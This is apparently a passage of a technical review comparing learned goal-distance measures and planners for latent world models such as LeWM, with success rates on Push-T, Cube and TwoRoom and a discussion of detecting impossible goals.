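On Push-T, the learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the recorded number of steps, compared with 0.79 for latent distance. But planning with the learned distance succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 86% for latent distance. Most failures came after the agent had touched the block and needed to adjust the block's angle precisely. Estimating time to the goal more accurately can therefore still make planning the final movements less successful.

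#### Reinforced Planning

Sommer and Schilling train a critic V(z, z_g) to estimate the cost-to-go, which is lower when fewer steps remain. The critic is also a Metric Residual Network, and it learns from recorded trajectories with Bellman-style updates and hindsight relabelling. They formally define the distance to an unreachable goal as infinite, but the network can output only finite numbers.

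They also replace CEM with a second network, which repeatedly improves a plan. It receives the current plan a, the critic's value for the plan's imagined end, and the gradient that shows how changing each action would change that value. After K improvements, its loss is

V( H(a_K, z), z_g ) + a regulariser,

where H is the world model's prediction of where the plan ends. The loss rewards any plan that lowers the estimated cost, whether or not the goal is possible. The table gives success rates in per cent with LeWM as the world model. RP1 is the complete system.

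| Task | CEM, latent distance | CEM, critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goals 100 steps away | 13 | 73 | 99 |
| Cube, goals 100 steps away | 58 | 78 | 85 |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80 | 63 | 95 |

RP1 needed only 9 imagined plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. A robot that did nothing succeeded in 45% of the Cube episodes, and in 56% of those with goals 25 steps away, so the Cube scores should be read with caution.

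The failures on Cube show that a planner can also accept an impossible plan because the world model is wrong. LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the gripper after a missed grasp. Even a perfect critic would judge that imagined state to be close to the goal, so the planner would still choose a plan that can't work. Sommer and Schilling trained the world model on the failed attempts and then retrained the planner. Success on the nearer goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, and these false grasps became much rarer.

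#### Time-to-Goal

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, leave LeWM unchanged and train a small network f on top of it. Their distance is

d(a, b) = α ‖f(a) − f(b)‖,

where α is a learned scale. Training takes three states from one trajectory: an anchor, a near state k steps later, and a far state another Δ steps after that. The loss is

max( 0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far) ).

The loss is zero whenever the far state is at least m further from the anchor than the near one. With m = 1, the network could place four successive states at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, or at 0, 10, 25 and 70. Both give a loss of zero, so a distance of 25 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps. Yu and Ye call this distance a relative temporal cost. A planner can't directly apply a cut-off such as "refuse anything more than 50 steps away" to it.

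The distance is also symmetric, so a network trained on trips from A to C assigns the same short distance to the trip from C to A, even when that trip is impossible. All three states in each training example come from the same trajectory, so nothing in the loss pushes unreachable pairs apart.

Reachability estimates can still greatly improve success on reachable goals. Average success over four tasks rose from 32.7% with latent distance to 63.0% with a reachability estimate. Success rose from 18.0% to 58.7% in an ant maze, from 40.7% to 78.7% in a four-room world, from 32.0% to 63.3% on Cube and from 40.0% to 51.3% on Push-T. For these results, the planner averaged the distance over the last one or two imagined states. Averaging over the whole imagined trajectory instead cut success on Cube to 4.0%, probably because it penalised the approach and grasp needed before the cube can move.

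The table compares what each number would offer a system that wanted to refuse impossible goals.

| Method | What the number means | What training does with unreachable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Difference between encoded images | Nothing specific |
| RC-aux | Score for arriving within h steps | Pushes the score to 0, along with that of some reachable pairs |
| Value-guided JEPA | Discounted number of steps | Pushes the distance towards a maximum set by γ |
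| Temporal-Distance-JEPA | Approximate recorded steps | Pushes the distance up to a margin, along with that of some reachable pairs |
| Reinforced Planning | Estimated cost-to-go | Depends on the goals chosen in relabelling |
| Time-to-Goal | Order in time, without units | Nothing specific |

RC-aux and value-guided JEPA have the clearest numbers to threshold. Neither comes with measured rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

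### Tests with impossible goal images

No paper from June 2025 to early December 2026 appears to test how well these planners detect closed-off, nonexistent or out-of-distribution goal images. The closest test uses unfamiliar goals but doesn't measure how well planners detect them.

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced the goals of four standard tasks with other achievable goals. In the Push-T training data, for example, the agent almost always moves towards a block, but in the new version, Avoid-T, it has to move around the block. Each position and each movement appears in the training data, but many of the combinations are rare. LeWM and other world models often did worse on the new goals. In tasks that involve contact with objects, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even for models that received the exact state instead of images.

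All the AnyGoal tasks are possible, so a detector that rejected any of them as unfamiliar would be wrong. The study also found that changing the action affected the model's prediction less where the recorded agent nearly always acted the same way. In the extreme case, a model would predict that the agent reaches the block whatever it does, so every plan would look successful. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a grid world with moving distractors that the agent couldn't control. As they added distractors, the model's predictions for different actions became almost identical and the agent got much worse at reaching its goals, although the prediction loss kept improving. Neither study measured whether a model could detect an impossible goal.

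Several other methods check the model's predictions. Maes and colleagues showed that LeWM assigns higher surprise to physically implausible events. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found that false predictions concentrate where training data are thin and that signals available at run time can predict them. *MEND* (2026) detects false latent predictions with a score of up to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such checks could catch the false prediction that the cube attaches itself to the gripper. They would miss many closed-off goals, because the predictions there can be entirely correct, as when a model predicts that an agent in C will stay in C.

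Robots that follow written instructions can be told when to refuse. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should abstain, uses a prompt that instructs the model not to act if a request is impossible or names an object that isn't visible. A planner that searches for the lowest cost can output only a sequence of actions, so it would need an added rule for refusing.

TwoRoom would suit a test of such a rule because closing the door would seal off one room, as in the sealed maze suggested for OGBench. The training data would also need to include closed doors. Otherwise a high distance might only mean that closed doors were new to the network, and the test would not separate closed-off goals from out-of-distribution ones.
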